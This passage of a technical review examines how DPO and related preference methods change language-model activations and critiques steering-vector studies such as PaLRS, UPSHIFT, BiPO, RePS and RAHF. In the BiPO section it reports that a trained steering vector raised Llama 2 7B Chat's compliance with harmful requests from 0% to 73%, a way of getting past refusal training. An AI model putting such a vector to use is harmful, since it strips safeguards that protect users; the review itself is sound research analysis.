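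To test whether a few directions are enough, Chaudhury rebuilt the tuned activations at layer 9 from their four largest components. Patching these in gave an average effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations. The paper is inconsistent about how much of the variance the four components hold, with about 15% in the text but a variance ratio of 0.986 in the table. The matching effect is much more striking if the true figure is 15% than if it is 98.6%, since in the latter case the rebuilt activations were almost the same as the full ones. Either way, the components describe the tuned model's activations as a whole, including everything they share with the base model's, so they don't isolate the difference that tuning made.

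The size of the effect is also puzzling. A gain of 160 in log-probability over a 200-token answer averages 0.8 per token, enough to more than double the chosen answer's relative probability at every token. If the patch covers the whole residual stream at every position, patching the last layer should reproduce the tuned model's preference almost exactly, because little computation remains after that. The small effects reported for late layers would then mean that the tuned model's preference differs little from the base model's, and that patching at layer 8 produces a stronger preference than either model has. Part of the peak could come from combining layers of two different models.

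Two other results fit poorly with a bottleneck at layer 8. Replacing the tuned model's activations there with the base model's changed little, so the tuned model's later layers can apparently produce the preference without the tuned activations. Chaudhury also used LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to predict the patching effect from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. Only layer 8 kept a nonzero coefficient, which Chaudhury takes as confirmation. But that coefficient is negative (−0.18), so a larger distance at layer 8 went with a smaller gain from patching. LASSO also tends to keep one layer and drop the others more or less arbitrarily when neighbouring layers have similar distances.

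Chaudhury acknowledges that the evidence is narrow, since it comes from one pair of small models and part of one dataset. Chaudhury also describes the Instruct model as supervised fine-tuned in the methods section but as the DPO model in a figure caption, so it's unclear what training the study examined. Turning a base model into an Instruct model includes teaching it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of preference training.

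### Late layers or middle layers

Layer 8 of 16 is halfway through the network, while layers 22 to 30 of 32 are about 70% to 95% of the way through. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two papers measured different things. Raina and colleagues looked at how the activations had changed by each layer, and Chaudhury looked at how much a change at each layer affects the output.

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so changes can accumulate. If training made each of 32 layers add 0.1 units more along the same direction, the shift would be 0.8 at layer 8 and 3.2 at the end. A change made only at layer 8 could also persist in the stream and grow as later layers respond to it. A large shift near the output therefore doesn't show that training mainly changed the late layers.

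Intervening in the middle layers has the advantage that many later layers can still act on the change, as in the steering experiments on time preference. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2025) cites similar findings from single-layer steering, where middle layers were often more effective than the last. To find out where training itself has to make changes, the paper restricts DPO's weight updates to one block of layers at a time and compares the results.

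### Shallow steering or deeper change

The evidence supports a modest version of the shallow view, in which DPO seems to work largely by adjusting how a model uses abilities it already has. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) argues this for the ability to answer from a supplied text instead of from memory. DPO brought five models from three families close to the maximum score on questions like those in its training data. One 3-billion-parameter model gained about 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. On this account, behaviour can change a great deal even when the internal change is small.

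Raina and colleagues' stronger claim, that DPO teaches models to behave but not to believe, doesn't follow from the geometry. Marks and Tegmark found that some models represent the truth of a statement along roughly one direction, so moving activations along a single direction could change what a model treats as true. A change in many directions could affect only tone and formatting. Finding out whether training changed a model's beliefs or only its behaviour requires behavioural tests, such as whether the model still gives the trained answer when the question is reworded and whether its other answers are consistent with that answer.

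Findings about DPO don't automatically apply to other kinds of preference training. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) found that online reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on answers it has just written, made internal activity stronger and more varied. DPO showed no consistent increase over supervised fine-tuning. The paper attributes the difference to DPO's fixed set of answers, which limits how much the model explores.

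A short search found no 2026 paper that repeats either the D-STEER measurements or Chaudhury's. The closest to a follow-up is *MetaSteer*, in which Jafari and colleagues used the DPO loss to train small changes to a model's attention weights, then compared the average shift for each concept with the direction from contrastive activation addition. The agreement varied by concept. This neither replicates nor refutes the earlier work, because their method is not ordinary DPO training and, as they note, a low cosine wouldn't rule out some other fixed direction.

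A direct test would compare the average training shift with the original model's chosen-minus-rejected direction, using the same preference data, layer and token position for both. It would report their cosine similarity alongside the value from a shuffled-label run. Adding each vector to the original model would then show what share of DPO's effect it recovers on new prompts. The results would be easier to interpret if the preference were known in advance, as in an experiment that trained 50 models to prefer certain words.

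## Steering with one averaged direction

The simplest test of a chosen-minus-rejected direction is to add it to a model and see whether the answers improve. La Cava and Tagarelli did this for mathematics and programming in September 2025. They reported that, with 100 preference triples per subject, the method scored at least as well as preference training and took as little as about a thousandth of the time. Two studies from 2026 built similar averages to adapt a model to particular people's preferences. In all three studies, the benefits shrank or vanished when the direction was added too strongly.

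### How PaLRS builds its vector

La Cava and Tagarelli begin their method, PaLRS, with many candidate directions. They ran the model on the chosen and rejected answers and computed a difference of means at several token positions in every layer from 30% to 90% of the way through the network. With five positions, this gives 95 candidates for the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B.

To choose among them, they took the average activation on chosen answers at each layer, μ, and looked for the candidate r with the largest projection onto it:

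(r · μ) / |μ|

They then simplified this to r · μ. Within a layer, |μ| is the same for every candidate, so both formulas pick the same one, but they can pick different candidates when the search covers several layers. Suppose the best candidate at layer 15 has r · μ = 30 with |μ| = 10, and the best at layer 25 has r · μ = 60 with |μ| = 25. The projections are 3.0 and 2.4, so the original formula picks layer 15 and the simplified one picks layer 25. Activations usually get longer with depth, so the simplified formula tends to favour late layers. Four of the ten directions used for the published results came from the last layer the search allowed.

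The rule also favours directions that point the same way as the average activation, on the theory that adding one strengthens what is already there. But Llama and Mistral models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each block, so if the added vector were exactly parallel to an activation, the next block would receive the same input as before. Most of the steering effect must come from the part of the vector that isn't parallel, which the rule doesn't count.

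The last step before steering sets the length of r to that of μ:

r̂ = (|μ| / |r|) r

Steering is then the usual addition, so a coefficient of 0.2 adds a vector a fifth as long as the average chosen activation.

### Scores with and without the vector

La Cava and Tagarelli tested five open chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks scored by running the code. For each model, they built one vector from mathematics data and one from programming data.

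| Model | GSM8K: unsteered | Maths vector | Code vector | HumanEval: unsteered | Maths vector | Code vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

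Every vector raised the score in its own subject, by 7 points on average for both mathematics and code. The average change in the other subject was close to zero, though individual results moved by up to 5 points in either direction. OLMo did slightly better at mathematics with the code vector than with the mathematics vector, so its small gain from the mathematics vector may not be specific to mathematics.

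Five multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and reasoning checked for side effects. Scores for four of the models changed by less than 1% on average. Llama 3B lost 3.2% with the maths vector, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 0.78 to 0.73. These tests are weak evidence of whether longer answers got worse.

A higher score doesn't always mean better reasoning, either. In one example that La Cava and Tagarelli present as an improvement, a dentist drills 4 of James's 30 teeth and caps 7 more teeth than he drills, and the question is what percentage he fixes. The right method adds 4 and 11 to get 15, or 50%. The steered Llama 1B subtracted 4 from 30 and then 11 from 26, which also gives 15. GSM8K answers are scored only on the final result, so this one would count as correct.

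### How much the search could explain

La Cava and Tagarelli ran small tests, using reduced versions of benchmarks from *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024). *tinyBenchmarks* found that 100 curated questions were enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,000 questions. The reduced GSM8K set also has 100 questions. *tinyBenchmarks* didn't reduce HumanEval, which has 164 problems in full. However, every percentage change La Cava and Tagarelli report for HumanEval matches scores in exact hundredths, which could mean that they used 100 problems or that they rounded the scores before calculating the changes.

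With 100 independent questions, a score of 0.72 has a standard error of 4.5 percentage points. Both versions of the model answered the same questions, so the error in comparing them depends on how many answers changed. If steering corrected 10 of Llama 8B's answers and spoiled none, chance would produce a result this one-sided about once in 500 tries. If it corrected 20 and spoiled 10, the gain would still be 10 points, but chance would produce an imbalance that large about once in 10 tries. The published scores don't show how many answers changed in each direction.

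La Cava and Tagarelli treat any gain that consistently exceeds 2% as significant because they cite 2% as the reduced tests' average estimation error. An average error is too low a threshold for comparing two models. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) estimated the smallest gap in ability that reduced tests can reliably detect. For 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it was 3.7 points with the tinyBenchmarks method and 4.4 with random questions. The figure for GSM8K may differ, but by this standard the gains for OLMo in mathematics and Llama 8B in code are too small to detect reliably.

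The choice of settings is a bigger problem. The scores are for the best combination found by a grid search over the steering coefficient and the random seed that selects the 100 triples. The appendix also lists the layer and token position as grid-search results, although the selection rule should have fixed both. La Cava and Tagarelli describe no validation set and plotted the coefficient's effect on GSM8K and HumanEval, so they probably chose the coefficient on the test questions. They advise users to tune it on held-out preference data, which would avoid the problem.

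The score changes in the other subject give a rough idea of how much a search could gain from noise alone, since presumably nobody chose the settings to improve them. Their typical size (root mean square) is 3 points. If a vector had no real benefit and each setting moved the score at random by that much, the best of 20 independent settings would gain 5.6 points on average, and the best of 100 would gain 7.5. The observed gains averaged 7 points. Settings that share a layer or a sample of triples aren't independent, which lowers the gains expected from noise, and the number of settings tried isn't public. The gains could be real, but rerunning the same settings on the remaining GSM8K questions would give much stronger evidence.

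### What the model was reading

La Cava and Tagarelli left out the question when they computed the directions, to keep it from diluting the signal. They read the activations at the template tokens that follow an instruction, just before the model would start its reply. In Llama 3's chat format, five tokens close the user's turn and open the assistant's, and the positions they selected are all among those five. So the answers seem to have been placed where the user's message normally goes.

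If so, the model processed each answer as a user message, without the question in its context. Its activations could reflect whether the arithmetic in a worked solution was correct, but not whether the solution addressed the right problem. They would also reflect how the model was about to respond to such a message. A direction built this way could still encode something useful, such as careful step-by-step working. A useful comparison would be a direction built from answers placed in the assistant's turn, after their questions.

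Small angles between the chosen and rejected activations of the same pair are also weak evidence that the differences point in a common direction. La Cava and Tagarelli found mostly small angles of this kind and concluded that the differences were mostly consistent across pairs. But one pair could have activations (10, 1) for the chosen answer and (10, 0) for the rejected one, while another has (10, 0) and (10, 1). The angle is under 6 degrees in both pairs, yet the differences are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which cancel. Measuring consistency requires comparing the differences with one another, as the section on choosing pairs explains.

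### The comparison with DPO and SimPO

La Cava and Tagarelli also trained each model with DPO and with SimPO, a variant that needs no frozen copy of the starting model. They tried 100, 1,000 and 10,000 preference pairs and kept the best score. On GSM8K, PaLRS tied with SimPO for Llama 1B and beat both methods for the other four models, by 2% for OLMo, 10% for Llama 8B, 13% for Llama 3B and 29% for Mistral. On HumanEval, it tied with SimPO for Llama 8B and beat both methods by 9% to 28% for the other four models.

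These percentages imply that training barely helped. On GSM8K, Llama 3B would have scored about 0.62 after training, the same as before. Mistral would have scored about 0.41, below its original 0.45.

The training schedule may explain this result. For DPO on 100 pairs, three passes with a batch size of 32 come to between 9 and 12 weight updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 5. On 10,000 pairs, one pass with a batch size of 256 comes to about 40 updates, 20 of them in the warm-up. The comparison therefore shows that PaLRS can beat a very short training run, but it provides little evidence about DPO with a longer schedule. The next section covers Wedgwood and colleagues' comparison of a direction of this kind with both DSPA and DPO.

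PaLRS saves time over DPO and SimPO, but how much depends on which steps are counted. For Llama 8B on mathematics, PaLRS took about 25 seconds, DPO took 2,444 seconds, and SimPO took about 57 times as long as PaLRS. For code, PaLRS was reported to be up to about 1,000 times as fast as both methods. The 25 seconds almost certainly excludes a search in which the model answers 100 questions at each setting. Anyone who repeats that search would need to add its time, which may well exceed the time needed to make the vector.

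None of these experiments included a random vector of the same length, a vector with its sign reversed or one built from shuffled labels. The best substitute is the vector from the other subject, which had little average effect. This counts in favour of PaLRS, but a fair test would give the other subject's vector the same search over seeds and coefficients.

### Directions from users' requests for changes

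Users reveal preferences without labelling anything when they ask a model to shorten an answer or show its working. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, treat the first reply in a conversation as the rejected answer and a later, revised reply as the chosen one. For a user u with S conversations, the direction is

v = (1/S) Σ [h(revised) − h(first)]

They hoped that averaging would cancel out the topics and leave the recurring requests. They represented each reply by either its first token or the average over all its tokens, and used either the revision after the first request or the last one in the conversation. Averaging over all tokens and using the last revision worked best.

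The first reply here follows a single message, while the revision follows that message, the first reply and the user's feedback. Unlike in an ordinary preference triple, the part of the activation that depends on the preceding text therefore doesn't cancel. The direction will include whatever generally changes as a conversation gets longer or after a user asks for a correction.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 40 simulated users. To simulate each user, they gave a language model a profile of a real person from LinkedIn and had it hold 60 four-round conversations about trending topics with Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-32B. The Qwen model never saw the profile. They then steered the Qwen model with each user's direction on ten new topics. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given the same profile, judged pairs of answers without knowing which method had produced each one.

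They converted the judgments into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. For Qwen3-8B, the average rating rose from 1364 without steering to 1605 with the best setting. A gap of 241 points corresponds to winning about 80% of direct comparisons. Qwen3-32B improved by 250 points.

The users and the judge were all language models, and the profiles contained career facts but no stated preferences about answers. The simulated user and the judge therefore had to make similar guesses from the same profile about what, say, an accountant wants from a chatbot. If both relied on the same stereotype, steering towards it would score well whether or not the real person would have liked the result. The experiment shows that a direction can carry a consistent signal from one set of conversations to new topics, but not yet that people prefer the answers.

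Another test used PrefEval, a benchmark in which a user states a preference early in a conversation and, after unrelated dialogue, asks a question to which the preference applies. Steering raised Qwen3-8B's rate of suitable generated answers from 68.8% to 76.4%. With 1,000 examples, that gain is well outside sampling error, and Wang and colleagues tried only three coefficients. The result shows that steering helps the model follow a preference stated in the conversation, but it doesn't test the harder task of inferring a preference from past behaviour.

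### Reversed signs and other users' directions

The UPSHIFT experiments included two controls that PaLRS lacked. In the first, Wang and colleagues compared adding a user's direction with subtracting it, for all 40 users. At the best setting, adding it scored about 240 Elo points higher for Qwen3-8B and 282 for Qwen3-32B. This rules out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would raise the Elo score. It doesn't show that the direction is specific to the user, because a direction for more detailed or more responsive answers would pass the same test with every user. The gap also overstates the benefit of steering if subtracting the direction makes answers worse than they would be without steering.

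The second control replaced the user's own direction with other users' directions. The user's own direction still did better in every setting, by 32 to 72 Elo points for the smaller model and 37 to 105 for the larger one. A gap of 32 to 72 points corresponds to winning 55% to 60% of comparisons. That gap is much smaller than the gain of 241 points over no steering, which suggests that most of the benefit came from something the users' directions had in common. The figures can't simply be subtracted, though, because Elo ratings depend on which answers were in the comparison. The advantage over reversed directions also generally grew with the coefficient, while the advantage over other users' directions did not, as one would expect if the shared part produced most of the benefit.

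The personal part is also uncertain, because Wang and colleagues ran this control for only five target users. In their Elo system, one result between equally rated answers moves a rating by 16 points, so a rating keeps fluctuating by roughly 50 points however many comparisons follow. If the ratings were independent, the average gap for five users would have a standard error of about 25 points. Every gap was positive, which is encouraging, but the settings shared the same few users, so they don't count as separate confirmations.

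Two more controls would help explain the shared part. A direction built from users who continue the conversation without asking for changes would isolate the effect of conversation length. The second control is the average of all users' directions. If it does nearly as well as the personal directions, a single general direction would be enough for most purposes.

### Steering towards preferred levels of toxicity

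*Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs* (Diaconescu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, uses preferences from real people. They come from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated answers from language models and often disagreed. Diaconescu built a direction from 200 pairs of preferred and dispreferred answers and added it to Llama 3.1 8B at seven middle layers. Diaconescu measured success by the average gap between the new answer and the preferred one on three automatic scores, for toxicity, profanity and attacks on identity.

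On 100 prompts, this gap fell by 31% with a coefficient of 0.3 and by 24% with 0.6. The thesis's abstract gives these figures for the hardest prompts, but the results section shows that they cover all 100. Scores run from 0 to 1 and the gap started at only 0.021, so the absolute change was less than 0.01. MMLU accuracy stayed about the same.

Only the result at 0.6 was statistically significant (p = 0.007). Diaconescu reports that it remains significant after correcting for all 13 settings tested. But under the correction named in the thesis, the smallest of 13 p-values must be below 0.0038 when the next smallest are 0.035, as they are here, and 0.007 is above that threshold. The result is significant after correcting only for the five coefficients tested with this direction.

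Diaconescu argues that the direction captures people's values rather than just making answers milder, because it had little effect on harmless prompts and a large one on contested topics. But a direction that only reduced toxicity would give the same pattern, since answers to harmless prompts, such as one about comfortable shoes, have almost no toxicity to remove. A better test is to look at prompts where people preferred the harsher answer. In one example, about assisted suicide, the preferred answer had a toxicity score of 0.163 and the model's unsteered answer scored 0.118. Steering lowered the model's score to 0.047, further from the preferred answer. One example proves little, but separating all the prompts by whether people preferred the harsher answer would settle the question.

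For individual users, Diaconescu combined four directions (toxicity, identity attacks, profanity and threats), weighted by each person's ratings or by a preference model fitted to the choices in PRISM. Steering raised the probability of the person's preferred answer more than that of the dispreferred one in 59.9% of 197 cases with weights from ratings, 55.3% with weights from the fitted model, and 54.3% with the single direction used for everyone. Chance is 50% and the standard error is about 3.6 points, so it is uncertain whether personal weights work better than the single direction, and whether the single direction favours preferred answers at all.

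In the thesis, the combined vectors were on average 27 times shorter than the general one because positive and negative weights from the fitted model partly cancelled. They needed coefficients of 3.5 to 15 to have a comparable effect. Scaling them all to the same length made results worse, possibly because it amplified the vectors of users about whom the data contained little information.

### Why too much steering fails

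Strong steering failed abruptly in the Delft experiments. The perplexity of the answers, a measure of how improbable their wording is, rose from 7.7 without steering to 41 at a coefficient of 1.5 and 48,581 at 2.0, by which point the text had degenerated into repetition. With PaLRS, a coefficient of 1.0 was too high for every model. Llama 1B and Mistral had already deteriorated at 0.4 to 0.6, but Llama 3B still benefited at 0.8.

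Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, explain this by separating the coefficient's effects on what they call preference and utility. Preference is the log-odds of an answer that shows the intended trait over a matched answer that shows the opposite. Utility is the log-odds that the answer is valid, meaning that it is coherent and does what the prompt asks. A large enough coefficient can favour the trait while making a valid answer unlikely.

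The explanation assumes that activations on ordinary text occupy a limited region of activation space and that later layers process activations outside it less reliably. A validity factor D describes the loss as the coefficient m grows:

D(m) = [1 + (m − m₀)² / L]^(−p)

Here m₀ is the point on the steering path where it meets the usual region, L sets how far the activation can move before validity drops noticeably, and p sets how steeply it drops. Xu and colleagues fit these separately for positive and negative coefficients. The two log-odds are then

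preference = (am + b) D(m) + c

utility = u D(m) + w

The constant a is the gain in preference per unit of steering, and b is what the original activation contributes. The other constants set the starting levels. Near m₀, D is close to 1, so preference rises in a straight line. Further out, D falls. If p is above one half, D falls faster than am rises, and the gain from steering eventually disappears. If p is exactly one half, the gain levels off.

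As an invented example, let m₀ = 0, L = 1 and p = 1, with a = 4, b = c = 0, u = 6 and w = −3.

| Coefficient | Chance that a valid answer shows the trait | Chance that the answer is valid | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 86% | 71% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 44% |
| 2 | 83% | 14% | 12% |
| 4 | 72% | 7% | 5% |

Preference peaks at a coefficient of 1, but half of the answers are invalid at that value. The best overall result is near 0.5, so tuning the coefficient by comparing the probabilities of two prepared answers would make it too large. Scores on benchmarks such as GSM8K start to fall at a smaller coefficient because these benchmarks require a usable answer.

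Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B for psychopathy, power-seeking and ten everyday concepts. The curves explained 95% to 99% of the variation for difference-of-means vectors, but a close fit is easier to get when the preference curve has nine adjustable constants and the data vary smoothly. Xu and colleagues also inferred the loss of validity from the shape of the curves, without measuring how far activations had moved from their usual region. Their utility measure adds the probabilities of the two prepared answers, so it counts every other good answer as a failure. The account fits the rise and fall well, but other explanations are possible.

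The size of the PaLRS vectors makes it plausible. Suppose the added vector is perpendicular to an activation of the same length as μ. A coefficient of 0.2 turns the activation by 11 degrees, 0.6 turns it by 31, and 1.0, which makes the added vector as long as the activation, turns it by 45. In a model that rescales activations before each block, the original content reaches the next block at 98%, 86% or 71% of its former strength.

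The problem may get worse as the answer gets longer. Diaconescu attributes the collapse to accumulation, since each new token attends to stored information from earlier tokens that steering has already altered. Each new token also follows any odd text the model has already written. Xu and colleagues' curves don't capture this second effect because they come from prepared answers, so text the model writes freely could break down at a lower coefficient. Diaconescu suggests steering only the prompt and the first few tokens, but did not test this.

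Steering with an averaged direction can also reach its useful limit before the model's behavior has changed much. In the same two models, Xu and colleagues found that a difference of means raised accuracy on the psychopathy task from 50% to only 53% in one and 55% in the other. It did better on power-seeking, where the average score rose from 1.87 to 2.95 for Gemma and from 2.24 to 3.17 for Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 4.

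## Trained and prompt-dependent directions

An averaged direction can be too weak to change a behaviour, so researchers have trained the vector, or some of the model's weights, instead of averaging. A single vector can also work well for some prompts but badly for others, so researchers have chosen which features to edit based on the prompt. All these methods take more work than a subtraction, and they don't always work better.

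### Training the vector with BiPO

Bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO) learns a steering vector with a version of the DPO loss. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* because they distrusted the vectors from contrastive activation addition, which come from a single appended answer letter. In one example, the question is whether to claim buried gold in secret (A) or tell the authorities (B). They appended A, added the averaged wealth-seeking vector and let Llama 2 7B Chat continue. The model wrote that it could not recommend claiming the wealth without telling anyone. For dangerous requests, the continuation contradicted the appended answer in nearly every training example.

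Cao and colleagues concluded that an activation recorded while a model reads an answer may not represent the behaviour of giving that answer. Their examples support this for single-letter answers. The mismatch could be smaller for full-length answers because they give the model more to continue from. But in their tests, activations averaged over full answers also steered less well than trained vectors.

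BiPO freezes the model and trains only a vector v, which it adds to the activations h at one layer. Each training example contains a question, an answer that shows the target behaviour and an answer that shows the opposite. The loss is

L(v) = −log σ( d β [Δ(target) − Δ(opposite)] )

Δ(r) = log π(r | h + dv) − log π(r | h)

Here π(r | h) is the probability the unmodified model gives answer r, and π(r | h + dv) is the probability after the edit, so Δ(r) is the change in the answer's log-probability. The unmodified model serves as the reference, as the frozen copy does in DPO. The constant β, set to 0.1, scales the margin as it does in DPO.

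The remaining term, d, is +1 or −1, drawn at random for each batch. When d is +1, training adds v and the loss falls if the target answer becomes more likely relative to the opposite one. When d is −1, training subtracts v and the loss falls if the opposite answer becomes relatively more likely. The random sign penalises vectors that have the intended effect only when added or only when subtracted. For example, suppose a vector lowers the opposite answer's log-probability by 10 whether we add or subtract it, and doesn't change the target answer's. The loss is 0.31 when d is +1 and 1.31 when d is −1. The average, 0.81, is worse than the 0.69 we would get with no vector.

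At v = 0, the gradient of the loss is −β/2 times the average gradient of log π(target) − log π(opposite) with respect to the activations. A first step of plain gradient descent therefore moves v in the direction that most increases the target answer's average log-probability advantage over the opposite answer. A difference of means is instead the average difference in activations when the model reads the two answers, and the two directions need not agree.

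Trained and averaged vectors differed most in their effects on harmful requests. Without steering, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with none of 100 test requests. Adding either kind of averaged vector left the rate at 0%, but adding the BiPO vector raised it to 73%. Adversarial suffixes made the unsteered model comply with 16% of requests. Subtracting the BiPO vector cut this to 0% and subtracting the full-answer average cut it to 3%, but subtracting the single-letter average left it at 16%. MMLU accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of its original level, but that test used vectors for personas such as power-seeking, so it doesn't show how the harmful-request vector affects the model's other abilities.

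Cao and colleagues also report that their vector gave a wider range of control than DPO with a low-rank adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product adjusts a weight matrix. However, they trained the vector for 20 passes over the data and the adapter for 2. With 642 power-seeking examples and a batch size of 4, that is about 3,200 updates for the vector and about 320 for the adapter.

### What RePS changes

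BiPO did much worse when Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested it on AxBench in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. In this benchmark, the model has to work a concept into its answer, often one unrelated to the question. For example, it has to explain fixed assets in finance with terms from biochemistry. Each concept had 72 pairs, each with an ordinary answer and one containing the concept.

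Answers like these are very improbable under the original model, and Wu and colleagues suspect that BiPO's comparison with that model limits the vector's effect. The form of the loss makes this plausible. Suppose the steered answer's log-probability starts 120 below the ordinary answer's, and training narrows the gap to 70. With β = 0.1 the margin is 5, so the loss is only 0.007 and the gradient has almost vanished, even though the ordinary answer is still e^70 times as likely as the steered one.

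Their method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), drops the comparison. It also uses ℓ, the average log-probability per token, so that an answer's length matters less. For adding a concept, the margin is

M₊ = β₊ ℓ(steered | h + fv) − ℓ(ordinary | h + fv)

The strength f varies randomly during training, between 2 and 20 for Gemma 2 models. The weight β₊ is the gap between the two answers' original log-probabilities (120 in the example), or 1 if the gap is smaller than 1.

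For removing a concept, RePS doesn't subtract v. It deletes whatever positive component the activation has along v:

h′ = h − max(h · v, 0) v / |v|²

M₋ = β₋ ℓ(ordinary | h′) − ℓ(steered | h′)

The weight β₋ is usually 1 because the ordinary answer is already more likely. The full loss is −log σ(M₊) − log σ(M₋).

If β₊ is as large as the formula implies, the part of the loss for adding a concept is close to ordinary language modelling on the steered answer. Suppose both answers have 60 tokens, with average log-probabilities of −3 for the steered answer and −1 for the ordinary one. Then β₊ is 120 and M₊ is 120 × (−3) + 1, or −359. At that value −log σ(M₊) almost equals −M₊, so training would put 120 times as much weight on making the steered answer likely as on making the ordinary one unlikely. This would help explain why Wu and colleagues found high cosines between RePS vectors and vectors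 trained with a plain language-modelling loss.

An AI judge gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The table gives the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is zero if any of them is zero. The Gemma 2 columns differ in the layer steered and the list of concepts.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
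|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| RePS vector | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Language-modelling vector | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | – | – |
| BiPO vector | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |

Training helped on this task, since both the RePS and language-modelling vectors scored at least twice as high as the difference of means. The preference loss added less, and its advantage nearly disappeared at 12 billion parameters, where RePS scored 1.230 and language modelling scored 1.219, from a single training run each. A written prompt outscored all the vectors in every column but one.

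BiPO scored below the plain average in three of four settings, but this may partly reflect how Wu and colleagues trained it, which was quite different from Cao and colleagues' own training. Wu and colleagues searched learning rates of 0.04 and 0.08, while the BiPO paper used 0.0005. Wu and colleagues' chosen hyperparameters gave BiPO 72 updates per vector, compared with 216 for RePS. They also didn't vary the strength during BiPO training, although they found that varying it made training more stable.

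Wu and colleagues also state that BiPO is less effective on production-sized models. They cite another team's experiment on Google's Gemini, because they tested BiPO themselves only on models with up to 9 billion parameters.

Vectors of this kind still have two practical problems. Someone has to choose a strength for each vector, which can mean sampling hundreds of answers, and editing every generated token can damage the text at any useful strength. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) train the strength together with the direction. For a model whose activations have n entries, they start the strength at a multiple of √n and the vector's entries at around 1/√n, and scale the two learning rates in the same way. For n = 4,096 these scales are 64 and 1/64, so their product stays near 1. The learning rates and starting sizes still need tuning, but only once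 for each layer of a model.

They also edit only a few tokens of the prompt. Later tokens attend to the edited ones, so the effect carries over into the answer. They report better AxBench results than from editing every token, which supports Diaconescu's untested suggestion to steer only the beginning of the text.

### What the preference loss learns

A preference loss needs pairs with a winner and a loser, but the winner doesn't have to be a human choice. In Cao and colleagues' power-seeking data, the winner is the answer that accepts more power. In AxBench, it is the answer that mentions the concept, however badly the concept fits the question. Both losses therefore produced attribute directions. If people chose the winners, the pairs would differ in a mixture of quality, length and style, as in ordinary preference data, and the loss alone couldn't separate them.

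In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured how people react to a trained attribute vector. They fine-tuned a vector in Llama 3.1 70B for relationship-seeking behaviour, which included warmth, humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. They applied it at five strengths, from subtracting the whole vector to adding it. In a calibration study with 297 people, relationship-seeking behaviour rose steadily with the strength, and coherence showed no significant trend.

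In the main experiment, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version of the model every weekday for four weeks. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones, but no more helpful. Moving further along the vector kept increasing the trait, but people found a moderate strength most appealing. The advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth.

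### Fitting the pattern into weights

RAHF (Liu et al., ACL 2024) uses the contrast between chosen and rejected answers to change the model's weights. The developer first fine-tunes the model on both kinds of answer, with an instruction that indicates which kind to produce. The developer then runs this model on the same text under each instruction and subtracts one set of activations from the other. Liu and colleagues call the difference an activity pattern. Finally, the developer trains a low-rank adapter to move the original model's activations towards their original values plus a multiple of this difference. Each text has its own pattern, so the adapter, unlike a fixed vector, can learn shifts that vary with the input.

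The best recent evidence on RAHF comes from Wedgwood and colleagues, who compared it with DSPA, their method based on sparse features, giving each method only 250 preference triples. RAHF had the highest AlpacaEval score on all three models they tested. On MT-Bench, it beat DPO for the two larger models, but for Gemma 2 2B it scored 3.71, below the original model's 3.91. RAHF also reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, from 74.2% to 68.8% for Gemma 2 2B and from 77.4% to 73.6% for the 9-billion-parameter model.

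In runs on Gemma 2 9B, RAHF took 8 hours 50 minutes on one H200 GPU and used up to 141 GB of memory. Building DSPA's feature map took 46 minutes and used 33 GB. Some of RAHF's running time may depend on the settings. The paper lists 64 passes over the data for the first stage in one place but uses two in its compute estimate.

Adapters don't need the intermediate activity pattern. Wu and colleagues trained them directly with the RePS loss. On Gemma 2 2B, the adapters scored about 0.80 in both settings, higher than single vectors. On Gemma 3 12B, they scored 0.95, compared with 1.23 for a single vector. They note that a more thorough hyperparameter search might have helped the adapters, so this result doesn't show that adapters are inherently worse in larger models.

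### Letting the prompt choose the edit

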